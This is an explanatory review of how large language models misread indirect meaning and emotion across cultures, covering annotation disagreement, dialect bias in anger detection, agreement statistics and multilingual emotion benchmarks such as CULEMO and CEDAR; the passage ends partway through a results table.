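# Cultural and Emotional Bias in Large Language Models: How Misreadings Reach Generated Text

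## What a misreading is and how it can reach the text a model writes

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and writes text in response, such as an answer, a translation, a summary or a story. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Cultural and emotional bias is a model's tendency to misunderstand what some writers mean or feel, either in a consistent direction or more often for one community than another. A misreading is a single mistake of this kind, an interpretation of a text that competent members of the writer's community would reject.

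Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *VakyArth*, a set of test questions on implied meaning in four Indian languages, describe a small and clear case. A Hindi speaker answers an invitation with "dekhte hain, try karungi", literally "let's see, I'll try". Native speakers recognise a polite no. Models predicted that she intended to come. (Singh and colleagues tested five models and do not say how many of them made this particular mistake.)

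Now suppose the host asks an assistant built on such a model to summarise the replies. It writes that the guest plans to attend, so the host counts her as coming. Or the host asks for a draft answer and gets "Great, see you on Saturday!" The guest must then either turn up or refuse outright, which she chose her phrase to avoid. The summary is arguably worse than the reply, because whoever reads it never sees the Hindi and so cannot notice the mistake. Both outputs are hypothetical. Singh and colleagues tested only the prediction, so further tests are needed to find out how often a wrong prediction leads to a wrong summary.

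### How a language model is made

Developers usually train a model in three stages, starting with pretraining. In this stage, a neural network (a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights) processes an enormous collection of text. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that came next, which means lowering the sum of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens) over the whole collection. The network learns what a phrase means only from the surrounding text, so it has little evidence of a polite sense that shows only in what the speaker does afterwards.

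Next comes instruction tuning, in which developers train the network on requests paired with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing with more questions. This stage seems to help models understand implied meaning. According to Singh and colleagues, Laura Ruis and colleagues found in 2023 that instruction-tuned models did much better at this than models with pretraining alone. In preference training, raters, who may be people or other models, compare several answers to the same request, and training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. If the raters take "I'll try" as a promise, they will reward answers that do the same.

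A language model uses the same network to interpret text and to write it. To produce each token, the network processes all the preceding text, including the user's message and its own output so far, through one set of weights. No separate component works out what the guest meant before the reply is written. The network responds to both "Does she intend to come?" and "Draft a reply to her" by continuing the text.

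There is good reason to expect a misreading to show up in the output, but it may not, because the same model can interpret something differently when the request changes. Singh and colleagues found that how well a model translated did not track how well it picked the right meaning from a list. An auditor therefore has to check what a model writes whether it passes or fails such a quiz.

### Error, bias and cultural knowledge

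A model's misreadings can be biased in direction or against a group. A model that mistakes refusals for promises, but never the reverse, is biased in direction. It will overcount who is coming every time, and collecting more replies will not help. If it made both errors about equally often, its headcounts would be noisy but roughly right on average. It could still be biased against a group if it made many more errors on Tamil messages than on English ones. An average score can hide both biases.

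In VakyArth, the models' errors seem to lean toward literal readings. VakyArth tested open-weight models of 8 to 111 billion parameters, including Gemma-4-31B and Command-A. Its multiple-choice questions offer four interpretations, and the test writers deliberately included literal ones among the wrong answers. On questions where one wrong option was clearly the literal reading, the models chose it in 59.1% of their errors, compared with 33.3% if they had picked among the three wrong options at random. That baseline makes the finding look slightly stronger than it is, because it assumes that all three wrong options are equally tempting, and the literal reading may simply be the most plausible of them. Still, someone acting on the models' answers would get literal readings far more often than random error would produce.

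A model can know a good deal about a culture and still misread its members. Many benchmarks ask for cultural facts, such as which greeting is polite or what people eat at a festival. Singh and colleagues distinguish such tests from their own, which ask what a speaker meant on a given occasion. A model could recite the fact that Hindi speakers often avoid a direct refusal. To understand the guest, it must also recognize that the guest's reply to the invitation is an indirect refusal. Sometimes the model lacks the fact itself, and reasoning about the speaker won't supply it. Lacking a fact and failing to apply it probably need different repairs.

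### Emotion, sentiment and indirect meaning

Psychologists have no agreed definition of emotion, but most would accept that anger or grief is a response to something that matters to a person, and that it can involve a feeling, changes in the body, an expression and an urge to act. Sentiment is coarser. It is whether a text expresses a favourable or unfavourable attitude. "The room was filthy" has negative sentiment, but the guest who wrote it may have been furious, disgusted or merely tired.

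Valence and arousal are two scales for describing a feeling. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from inactive to highly activated. *Investigating Culture and Emotion* (Tsai, 2024) places excited and elated as pleasant and high in arousal, and calm and serene as pleasant and low in arousal. Among unpleasant feelings, fearful and hostile are high in arousal, while dull and sluggish are low. Because fear and hostility are close together on both scales, a model can confuse them and still score well on valence and arousal, even though the two feelings call for very different replies.

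Indirect meaning is what a speaker conveys through context and convention without stating it. The guest who says "I'll try" is refusing without saying no. Irony is a special case, in which someone says something other than what they mean and expects to be understood. Sarcasm is irony aimed at a target. In a Punjabi example from VakyArth, an aunt greets a latecomer by announcing that the VIP has arrived and the programme can begin. All five models interpreted this as a warm welcome. Because the aunt uses positive words to express a negative attitude, missing the irony also means misreading the emotion. Older software could not avoid this mistake. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2021) point out in *From Text to Thought* that a program that only counts positive words cannot tell whether the writer meant them ironically.

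### Are emotions universal?

A test of emotion reading needs a right answer, and what counts as one depends partly on an old dispute in psychology over whether some emotions are common to all humans. Paul Ekman made the best-known case that they are. He and Wallace Friesen asked people to match photographs of faces to emotion words or situations. People in very different literate societies largely agreed, as did members of a preliterate community in New Guinea, who could not have learned the expressions from films or magazines. In *Facial Expression and Emotion*, Ekman (1993) counts anger, fear, disgust, sadness and enjoyment as having distinctive universal expressions, but thinks the evidence for surprise, contempt and interest is much weaker.

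Ekman and Friesen proposed that people do not always show what they feel, because cultures have display rules, which are norms about who may show which emotion, to whom and when. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) summarises the classic experiment, in which Japanese and American students watched stressful films. The two groups made a similar range of faces, but when a high-status experimenter was in the room, the Japanese students masked their feelings with smiles while the Americans carried on as before. The experiment had only 50 participants, but the 21 studies Gallant and colleagues reviewed point in a similar direction. They concluded that people produce emotional expressions in largely universal ways, with cultural variations that depend on whether the expression is posed or spontaneous.

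How impressive the agreement looks depends on the standard. Ekman set his critics a demanding test when he challenged them to find a face that at least 70% of one group called one emotion and a similar share of another group called a different one. He said that nobody had found one. *The Cultural Shaping of Emotion (and Other Feelings)* (Tsai, 2013) reports from Ekman's later data that 95% of Americans matched a smile with happiness, against 69% of Sumatrans. Happiness is the majority answer in both places, so this does not refute Ekman's claim. But a model that labelled every Sumatran smile "happy" would contradict nearly a third of Sumatran judges. The method also inflates agreement, since people agree more when they choose from a short list of words than when they supply their own, as Gallant and colleagues note.

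Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) made the broadest challenge in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, which reviewed studies of adults in many societies, infants and people blind from birth. They concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that the link varies too much across situations, individuals and cultures to reliably tell what someone feels from their face. A scowl often conveys something other than an emotion. Ekman had conceded part of this in 1993. His studies showed participants faces without speech, gesture or setting, and he wrote that such studies established what a face can signal, not what it typically does.

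Newer evidence gives both sides something. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. The feelings people reported were similar across the groups, along 21 distinct dimensions, while many facial movements differed in intensity. This fits Ekman's picture of common feelings under different display rules quite well. Only 61 of the participants were Japanese, though, and the instructions told everyone to use their face expressively, which is hardly how display rules operate at a dinner table. (Cowen was then at Hume AI, a company that builds software for measuring emotional expression.)

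Jeanne Tsai, a psychologist at Stanford, expected culture to change emotional responses but mostly did not find this effect. When European Americans and Asian Americans relived emotional episodes or argued with their partners, the two groups differed little in heart rate, skin conductance or reported feelings, although European Americans smiled more. They differed more in what they wanted to feel, which Tsai calls ideal affect. European Americans valued excitement and enthusiasm more, and East Asian Americans valued calm more, but the two groups reported actually feeling almost the same. This difference in ideal affect leads people to misread each other, and Tsai writes that North Americans often take an Asian American's calm for disengagement. A model trained mostly on American text might misread a quiet, courteous email in the same way, though Tsai's studies of people cannot show that it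 does.

In *Between Us*, Batja Mesquita, a cultural psychologist at the University of Leuven, argues that emotions take shape in relationships, and that an emotion word stands for the episodes a community has learned to call by that name. She and her colleagues interviewed Americans about anger and Japanese people about ikari, the corresponding word. One Japanese student felt ikari when her grandparents suggested she was never home, but she kept it to herself and reasoned that they worried because they cared. Japanese respondents often tried to understand and accommodate the other person, while Americans dwelt on the injustice and opposed them. A translator who writes "she was angry" is using the correct dictionary equivalent, but may lead an English reader to expect a quarrel.

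These differences also exist between Western societies, not only between East and West. In *Emotions in “the world”*, Boiger, De Deyne and Mesquita (2013) compared two individualist societies and found that everyday practices promoted anger in the United States and shame in Dutch-speaking Belgium.

The two camps agree on more than this history suggests. Ekman accepted that culture governs how people display emotion and influences what sets it off, and Tsai found bodily responses that hardly varied between her groups. They still disagree about whether culture regulates an emotion that is already there or helps make the emotion what it is. This disagreement matters in practice for anyone auditing a model. On Ekman's view, a polite smile may hide anger, which a good reader recovers. Mesquita's view implies that "anger" may be the wrong thing to look for, and that a good reader asks what is at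 stake for the person and what usually happens next.

Most of this evidence concerns faces, but a language model reading a chat message has only words, so a study of vocabulary by Jackson and colleagues is closer to its situation. They recorded which of 24 emotion concepts share a word in 2,474 languages, assuming that speakers see such concepts as similar. The groupings varied between language families more than three times as much as groupings of colours did. For example, anxiety was grouped with fear in Tai-Kadai languages and with grief in Austroasiatic ones. Yet emotion concepts clustered everywhere by valence (how pleasant or unpleasant they are) and, to a lesser extent, by arousal (how physically activating they are).

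That would suggest trusting pleasant-or-unpleasant judgements across cultures and distrusting finer labels. But Cowen and colleagues found that their English-language and Japanese participants agreed better on many specific emotions than on valence or arousal. Their study compared reactions to the same film clips, whereas the other compared the vocabulary of thousands of languages. The vocabulary evidence seems the better guide for text, but it does not justify treating any single scale as culture-free.

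### Four links from data to reuse

An error like the one about the Hindi invitation can enter or spread at four points, and the evidence needed is different at each.

1. The labels and training data. Text in which "try karungi" is rare, or annotators who mark it as acceptance, can teach a model the wrong reading. A wrong reference label (the human judgement against which a model's reading is scored) can also make a correct model look mistaken.
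2. The model's reading. Given the message, does the model predict that the guest will come? Direct questions can test this, as VakyArth does, although a multiple-choice list may prompt an interpretation that the model would not have reached unaided.
3. The output. A summary can turn the refusal into a promise, and a reply can thank the guest for accepting. A word-for-word translation might do less harm, since "let's see, I'll try" leaves an English reader some room for doubt.
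4. The reuse of that output. A calendar program books a seat from the summary, or a second model answers the guest on the basis of it. Developers may also train a later model on such summaries, which returns the error to the training data. By this point the Hindi sentence may be gone, and a competent speaker who checks the summary would find nothing in it to object to.

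## Deciding whose reading counts as correct

To say that a model misread a message, an auditor needs a reference label, which is a reading supplied by people, to compare with the model's reading. The auditor must decide who those people are, how much of the conversation to show them, and what to do when they disagree. An auditor who starts from an existing dataset inherits its builders' choices.

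### The GoEmotions dataset

*GoEmotions* (Demszky et al., 2020) is a useful case because its builders published every rater's answers. They collected 58,009 short English comments from Reddit, a discussion site whose users lean young and male, and asked 82 raters which emotions each writer was expressing. The raters were all native English speakers from India. They could pick any of 27 emotions, or neutral if they were not sure of any. Three raters read each comment, and two more joined if the first three had no emotion in common. All raters saw only the comment, without its author or subreddit (the themed forum it came from).

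Before training a model on these answers, the team dropped any emotion that only one rater had chosen for a comment. According to *GoEmotions*, 93% of the comments still had at least one label afterwards.

Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, later randomly sampled 1,000 of the comments and asked its own workers whether the original labels were reasonably accurate. They found strong errors in 308. For example, "hell yeah my brother" was labelled as annoyance, and "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." was labelled as love. Surge blamed missing context, as well as raters who did not know American slang and took swearing for hostility. One comment said that a man's "traps" hid the sun, which makes little sense without knowing that it came from a bodybuilding forum and refers to his trapezius muscles.

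Surge had an interest in this result, and its article recommends its own workforce as the remedy. With 1,000 random comments, the sampling error is about three percentage points, so 30% is a decent estimate of how often Surge's workers would object to a label. It is a weaker estimate of how often the labels are wrong, because Surge does not report how many workers judged each comment or how often they agreed.

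Still, the labels in Surge's examples are hard to defend, and Demszky and colleagues had no strong answer to the worry about their raters. They cited a study which found that Indian and American English speakers judge emotion in tone of voice along much the same dimensions, but judging tone of voice has little to do with understanding Reddit slang. Their own disclaimer lists the raters' background among the possible sources of bias.

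Another response to Surge is that many of these disagreements have no wrong side. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, picks out the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Five raters gave five answers:

- excitement and joy
- approval and relief
- admiration
- gratitude
- approval and desire

Only approval got two votes, so it became the label, although three of the five raters had not chosen it. A model that answered "relief" would get no credit, even though relief is a good reading.

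How much the raters disagreed depends on how agreement is counted. Demszky and colleagues report that at least two raters shared at least one label for 94% of comments. The blogger koaning, who worked for a company that sells an annotation tool, found in *Agree not to Disagree* that all the raters chose exactly the same labels for only 13.6%. Some raters almost always picked one or two emotions, while one picked as many as twelve for a single comment.

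Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026) show in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* that such differences are partly systematic. They compared each GoEmotions rater with others who had read the same comments, adjusting for how many labels that rater generally used. Raters still differed in which similar emotions they tended to mark together. The same person might often mark joy and excitement together but keep anger and annoyance apart. At least some of the disagreement is therefore about what an English word such as "annoyance" covers, and two people who disagree about that may still understand the comment the same way.

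Surge and its critics are probably both right, but about different comments. No one familiar with Reddit would accept annoyance as a reading of "hell yeah my brother", whereas several readings of the September comment are acceptable. An auditor can separate the two cases by asking annotators which readings they would reject, rather than which single reading is best, and this fits the definition of a misreading. Surge did ask this kind of question, and it recruited Americans who used Reddit heavily, but its commercial interest makes its findings less convincing.

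Annotators should see the same context the model will be given when people use it. If they read the whole thread but the model gets only one comment, some of its apparent misreadings will only reflect missing information. If the annotators don't see the thread either, their labels may be guesses.

### The writer, insiders and outsiders

The writer might seem the best authority on what a message expresses. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), 123 American social media users submitted 729 of their own posts and labelled the emotions in them, using the GoEmotions list. Six other people then labelled each post. Three were in-group annotators, who shared the writer's age band, gender and race, and three differed from the writer on at least two of these. Five models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled the posts.

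Nobody matched the writers well. The researchers measured the match with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision (P, the share of reported emotions that are correct) with recall (R, the share of actual emotions that the reader finds). The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R).

| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-group annotators | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| In-group annotators | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
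| Models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The models' lead came entirely from recall. They identified more of the emotions that writers had marked, but their labels were no more likely to be correct than those of in-group annotators.

If a grieving writer posts a cheerful joke, readers who laugh have not misread it. The writer's own emotion label is therefore the wrong standard for a misreading, though it may be the right one for a counselling chatbot, where the person's actual feelings matter. Observers also rely on visible cues. In the customer-service conversations of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), they often saw gratitude that the customers had not reported, possibly because the customers had typed "thank you".

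In-group annotators beat outsiders by 0.04, a statistically significant but small gain. Age, gender and race may be poor proxies for sharing someone's way of writing. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) warn that group identity does not reliably predict how an individual will label. Group identity matters for some tasks, such as judging whether African American English is toxic, but explains little in others. It seems better to recruit people who use the dialect or forum in question, and to test that they understand it.

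### Anger in African American English

In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025) recruited annotators in roughly this way. African American Vernacular English (AAVE) has its own grammar and its own conventions for joking. For example, "They be the real troublemakers" describes what people habitually do, and "You're a fool" is often friendly banter that outsiders hear as an insult.

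The team collected 2.7 million tweets posted in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014 and estimated the dialect density of each. Their software looked for features such as habitual "be", "ain't" and the missing verb in "She a nurse", scored each feature from 0 to 1, and averaged the scores. They counted a tweet as dialect-heavy if it scored at least 0.07. The measure is rough, but it had a correlation of 0.68 with the share of African American residents in the tweet's neighbourhood.

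They then had people label a sample of 875 tweets, about half of them dialect-heavy. Three African American annotators fluent in AAVE supplied all the reference labels for the dialect-heavy tweets. For the other tweets, the team also used nine annotators who did not speak AAVE.

SpanEmo, a widely used emotion classifier, wrongly labeled as angry 25% of the non-angry tweets with little dialect and 60% of the dialect-heavy ones. The researchers counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo scored it at 0.05 or more, a low threshold that probably inflated both rates. A higher threshold would produce fewer false positives, but it might or might not narrow the gap.

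GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, made far fewer mistakes of this kind, with a false positive rate for anger of about 12%. But its rate was 2.8 times as high on dialect-heavy tweets as on the others. That works out to very roughly 200 false alarms per 1,000 among dialect-heavy tweets and 70 per 1,000 among the rest. The ratio was only slightly lower, at 2.6, for Latimer, a GPT-based model that its developers trained further on oral histories and community publications. GPT-4o-mini also missed joy four times as often in dialect-heavy tweets.

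An overall score would not have shown any of this, because GPT-4o-mini's average precision across emotions was 57% on dialect-heavy tweets and 55% on the whole sample.

Swearing seems to explain part of the problem. The researchers fitted regressions for each annotator and model to see which dialect features went with which emotion labels. Use of the n-word had an average coefficient of 0.17 for in-group annotators, 0.20 for models and 0.29 for outsiders. For phrases like "some random-ass bar", the figures were 0.17, 0.24 and 0.21. The gaps for models are modest but consistent with Surge's complaint about GoEmotions. A reader who doesn't know the dialect well enough to use the rest of the sentence may treat a swear word as evidence of hostility.

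Over the full collection of tweets, the classifiers predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with a larger share of African American residents (a correlation of 0.27) and slightly less joy (−0.10). These figures exclude the GPT-based models, which were too expensive to run on all the tweets. Nobody labelled the full collection by hand, so the correlations could reflect misreading, real differences in mood, or both. Given the false positive rates, though, a map of anger across Los Angeles made with such a classifier would probably reflect dialect to some extent.

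The main weakness is that three people represent a whole community. About a quarter of the dialect-heavy tweets have a label from only one of them, and the rest have labels from two. For this reason, Dorn and colleagues call the labels "silver" rather than "gold". The two sets of tweets also had different mixes of annotators, which could explain some of the difference between them. But this probably worked against the finding, because in-group annotators reported more anger than outsiders did, and the more tweets they marked as angry, the fewer a model could wrongly label as angry. A cleaner design would score both sets against the same people's labels.

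### Measuring agreement

Two annotators can agree often just because one answer is common. If each calls 95% of messages "not angry" at random, they will agree about 90% of the time without reading anything. Chance-corrected agreement allows for this. The usual measure for two annotators is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

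Suppose Asha and Ben each read 100 messages and decide whether the writer is angry.

| | Ben: angry | Ben: not angry |
|---|---|---|
| Asha: angry | 15 | 5 |
| Asha: not angry | 15 | 65 |

Asha and Ben agree on 80 messages, so pₒ = 0.80. Asha says "angry" 20% of the time and Ben 30%. By chance they would both say "angry" on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of messages and both say "not angry" on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, so pₑ = 0.62. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.47, which means they achieved a little under half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

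In the GoEmotions data, kappa was 0.75 for gratitude, 0.31 for anger and 0.10 for grief. Gratitude is easy to label because people usually write "thanks". In the AAVE study, kappa for anger was 0.71 among in-group annotators and 0.50 among outsiders. This suggests people can agree quite well on anger when they know the dialect, though these annotators chose from a much shorter list of emotions than the GoEmotions raters did.

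Kappa can be very low even when annotators agree about nearly everything. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Gold vs. Translation*, asked three Danish annotators whether each of 100 test questions depended on local or cultural knowledge. All three agreed on 84 questions, yet a version of kappa for several annotators was only 0.25. Because 277 of the 300 answers were "yes", chance agreement was about 86%, and pairs of annotators agreed only slightly more often, about 89% of the time. The same thing can happen with anger, which is rare in most ordinary messages, so an auditor should report the raw agreement and the frequency of each label alongside kappa.

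A low kappa also cannot distinguish ambiguous texts from careless annotators. Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers about a quarter of the time. Giving annotators some items twice is an easy way to measure this inconsistency. Counting blank answers as "no emotion" can also lower measured agreement. Öhman and colleagues had three people annotate a Hemingway novel, and one of them labelled only 184 of its 1,677 passages. That person's agreement with another annotator had an F1 of 0.08 when blanks were counted this way, and 0.39 on just the passages that person labelled.

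High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels either, since annotators can share a mistake, as *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026) points out. Three raters who all mistake "hell yeah" for annoyance agree perfectly. Kappa measures consistency between annotators, so the auditor has to establish their competence separately.

### Majority vote or the full spread

Researchers usually handle disagreement among annotators by keeping the majority label and discarding the rest. The alternative is to keep all the labels and measure how closely a model reproduces their distribution. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition on this task, which partly used irony corpora that keep every annotator's label. One of its measures, the Manhattan distance, adds up the absolute differences between the proportion of annotators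 who chose each label and the proportion the model predicted.

Suppose three of five in-group annotators read a comment as banter and two read it as anger, a 60/40 split. Three models might score as follows.

| Model's answer | By majority vote | Distance from the spread |
|---|---|---|
| 100% banter | right | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |
| 55% banter, 45% anger | right | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1 |
| 45% banter, 55% anger | wrong | 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.3 |

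Scoring by majority vote marks the first model right, though it gives full confidence to one answer where competent readers disagree, and marks the third wrong, even though its answer is much closer to what those readers think.

Models are not good at reproducing the spread of human raters' answers. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, gave 2,000 GoEmotions comments to four models, 40 times each, and compared the spread of the models' answers with the raters', using a distance from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Qwen3-8B came closest at 0.45, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.56 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.59. The models' answers varied only slightly more on comments that divided the raters. All four models are fairly small, and larger ones may do better.

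An older classifier scored 0.30, but its developer had trained it on GoEmotions, so it had learned from these particular raters, including their mistakes. Its score therefore doesn't show that it understands emotion better than the newer models. Three of the four newer models reported disapproval 16 to 27 percentage points more often than the raters did. The models may be biased, or the raters may have missed a good deal of sarcasm, and the comparison doesn't show which.

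Majority labels cause a similar confusion. Demszky and colleagues' model reached an F1 of 0.46 against the filtered labels, which Kucharski calculated was better than 87% of the human raters. But this score measures how well the model predicts the majority label, which is a different skill from understanding Reddit comments.

Majority vote is right when the community has a settled reading and the dissenters have made a mistake. If nine out of ten Hindi speakers take "I'll try" as refusing an invitation, a model should not get credit for assigning a 10% chance to acceptance unless the tenth speaker had a reason for reading it differently. Majority vote also makes sense when someone has to act on a single answer, such as whether to count the guest as coming. The full distribution of readings is better when competent readers disagree, because a summary or reply should then leave the question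 open.

Both methods fail when insiders and outsiders disagree. Suppose three AAVE speakers read a tweet as banter and nine outsiders read it as anger. The majority label is anger, and the spread is 75% anger, so either method would reward a model for misreading the tweet. The auditor has to choose whose answers count before combining them. Leonardelli and colleagues' other test at least keeps the two groups' answers separate, because the system predicts each annotator's answer individually.

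The spread also loses some information. If fear gets two votes out of three and anticipation gets one, the same annotator may have seen both emotions, or the third may have seen anticipation instead of fear. Öhman and colleagues show that these cases produce identical proportions, so the individual answers are worth keeping even when the score does not use them.

### Test items from native speakers or from translation

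An auditor who wants to test a model in Hindi can have native speakers write new items or translate an English test. Translation is cheaper, but it carries over only what the English writers thought of, so a translated test is unlikely to include "dekhte hain, try karungi" as a refusal. A model could do well on that test and still misread the guest who says this.

Most evidence on this question comes from tests of knowledge. *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on Chinese-language tests with human judgements of the models. The correlation was 0.68 for a test written in Chinese, and 0.47 and 0.49 for two translations of an English test.

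Thellmann and colleagues ran 29 models on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages and on machine translations of MMLU, a broad English multiple-choice exam. Swedish university-entrance and professional exams ranked the models almost identically to the translated test, with a rank agreement of 0.89, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For questions about Swedish people and events, agreement fell to 0.51, meaning the two tests ordered about a quarter of all pairs of models differently. Those questions were also the only ones without multiple-choice answers, so the local content may not explain the whole drop.

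If this also holds for emotion and politeness, translated items should work for what the two communities share and fail for what is local. This is a guess based on exam questions, but implied meaning seems more local than shared.

Emotion can also get lost in translation. *CULEMO* (2025) reviews conflicting evidence. Some researchers found that emotion labels are preserved in machine translation into languages such as Finnish and Hindi, and attributed most changes to the difficulty of labelling. Another team found that about half of the English-to-Chinese machine translations they examined did not preserve the original emotion. Some languages have no matching word for an emotion. Tahitian, for example, has no direct word for sadness. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), a competition on emotion detection in more than 30 languages, also warns that translated datasets miss cultural nuance.

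Bad translation can make a test harder or easier. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) found that a science question in an Icelandic test used a word that does not exist in Icelandic. A model that gets such a question wrong has not misread it. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) describes earlier work showing that translation can also leave accidental clues. When translators handled two related sentences separately, the results shared fewer words than the English originals, and models could exploit that pattern without understanding either sentence.

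Translated items are still the right way to test whether a model treats the same content differently in different languages. Native speakers should label the translations afresh, because a sentence that is friendly in English may be cold or overfamiliar in Hindi. Items by native writers are better for finding misreadings, but their difficulty will vary between languages. A model that scores 80% in English and 60% in Hindi may simply have faced harder questions in Hindi. For a fairer comparison, researchers can give each test to native speakers who did not write it and measure how far the model's score is from theirs.

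## Testing whether a model reads emotion as people in a given culture do

Early evidence that models carry Western emotional norms into other languages came from Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*. They put 19 questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, such as how you would feel if guests kept their shoes on in your home. Eight volunteers, two for each of English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, then rated how well the answers matched what a native speaker would say. English answers did best, and answers to Chinese and Japanese prompts did worst. When the researchers asked in Japanese about confronting a friend in the friend's home, GPT-4 wrote that it would be fun and would deepen the friendship. (The Japanese verb in that question also suits a contest, so the model may have taken it to be about a game.)

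Havaldar and colleagues also examined XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model that represents each phrase as a point in a space of many dimensions. They measured the distance from each of 271 emotion words to all the others, then compared these patterns across languages. In models trained on a single language, the English and Spanish patterns had an average correlation of 0.22, and the English and Japanese patterns 0.06. In XLM-RoBERTa, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.49, and the English pattern differed least from its single-language counterpart. The researchers concluded that XLM-RoBERTa shifts other languages' emotion words towards English. But the single-language models came from different teams and used different training data, which probably explains some of the low correlations.

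Later researchers wrote hundreds of questions or more and had people in each culture supply the answers. Models still tend to score best in English, which supports part of the 2023 findings. But models can also be wrong about Americans, and some of the gaps between cultures come from how researchers built the tests. In most of these tests, the model reads a description of a situation and predicts what someone in it would feel. These predictions are easier to score than interpretations of real messages, but they are only indirect evidence of how well a model reads them. Still, a reader who expects the wrong feeling is probably more likely to find it in a message.

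### CULEMO and the neutral answer

*CULEMO* is a test with the same 400 questions in Amharic, Arabic, English, German, Hindi and Spanish. Its reference labels come from people in Ethiopia, the United Arab Emirates, the United States, Germany, India and Mexico, with at least five people answering each question in each country. They chose joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or neutral, and the majority answer in each country became its label. The labels often differed between countries. For example, failing to tip a waiter was labeled guilt in the United States, Ethiopia, India and Mexico, but neutral in Germany and the Emirates.

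The builders tested 11 models, all from 2024 or earlier. When the prompt named the country, the best scores were:

- Germany, 72% (Ministral-8B, a small model)
- United States, 65% (Ministral-8B)
- Mexico, 65% (GPT-4)
- United Arab Emirates, 61% (Ministral-8B)
- Ethiopia, 54% (GPT-4)
- India, 41% (Gemini 1.5 Flash)

The German score is much less impressive given that 87% of the German labels are neutral. A program that always answered "neutral" would beat all 11 models there and get 58% for the Emirates, three points below the best model. Ministral-8B may have outscored GPT-4 in these countries mainly by answering "neutral" more often.

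The German labels are somewhat doubtful. For a question about how you would feel if you were accepted as a medical student, the label is joy in five countries and neutral in Germany. German annotators may have taken "neutral" to mean "it depends", or some of them may have clicked through the task without much thought. Until someone finds out which, a low German score is poor evidence that a model misunderstands Germans.

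Naming the country seems to have changed GPT-4's answers very little. In six of the seven questions that *CULEMO* prints as examples, GPT-4 gave the same answer for all six countries. For instance, it predicted anger at an arranged marriage for every country, although the label was neutral for Germany, Ethiopia, India and Mexico. Seven hand-picked examples can't show how common this failure is.

### How Dai and colleagues built CEDAR

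*Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CEDAR, a benchmark meant to contain only situations that evoke different emotions in different cultures. It has 1,566 scenarios, each in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili, for a total of 10,962 items. Pictures accompany 400 of the scenarios, and the rest are text only. The model has to pick one of 14 emotions, with no neutral option: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise, amusement, awe, contentment, desire, embarrassment, pain, relief or sympathy.

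In one scenario, relatives reunite after months apart and greet each other with kisses on the cheek. The label is happiness in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, and embarrassment in Chinese and Japanese. In another, you finish your work early and secretly play games at your desk. The label is amusement in every language except Japanese, where it is embarrassment.

The team built the text items in five steps.

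1. They gathered statements about customs and manners, mostly from six existing datasets, and had GPT-4.5 turn them into about 42,000 short stories, each with a question about how someone feels.
2. Llama 3.3 rewrote the stories to address the reader as "you" and cut phrases that named a feeling. The team checked 100 of the results and found that this had worked in 93.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.5 guessed the emotion while playing a native speaker of each language. The team dropped stories on which the three models all disagreed, and also stories for which the majority guess was the same in every language. About 7,000 were left.
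4. They grouped similar stories and kept the one from each group whose guesses differed most between languages.
5. GPT-4.5 translated the stories and native speakers checked the translations. At least five native speakers then labelled each item, with two more joining if there was no majority.

The reference labels therefore come from people, but the models' guesses decided which stories people got to label.

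### The scores of 17 models

The table gives the percentage of items on which each model chose the reference label. A dash means the model does not support the language or cannot accept images.

| Model | Text, average | Text, English | Text, Japanese | With pictures, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.3 | 57.5 | 36.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-4o | 46.6 | 53.7 | 43.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 46.2 | 55.2 | 37.2 | 40.0 |
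| Kimi K2 | 45.5 | 56.7 | 39.7 | – |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3 | 53.9 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
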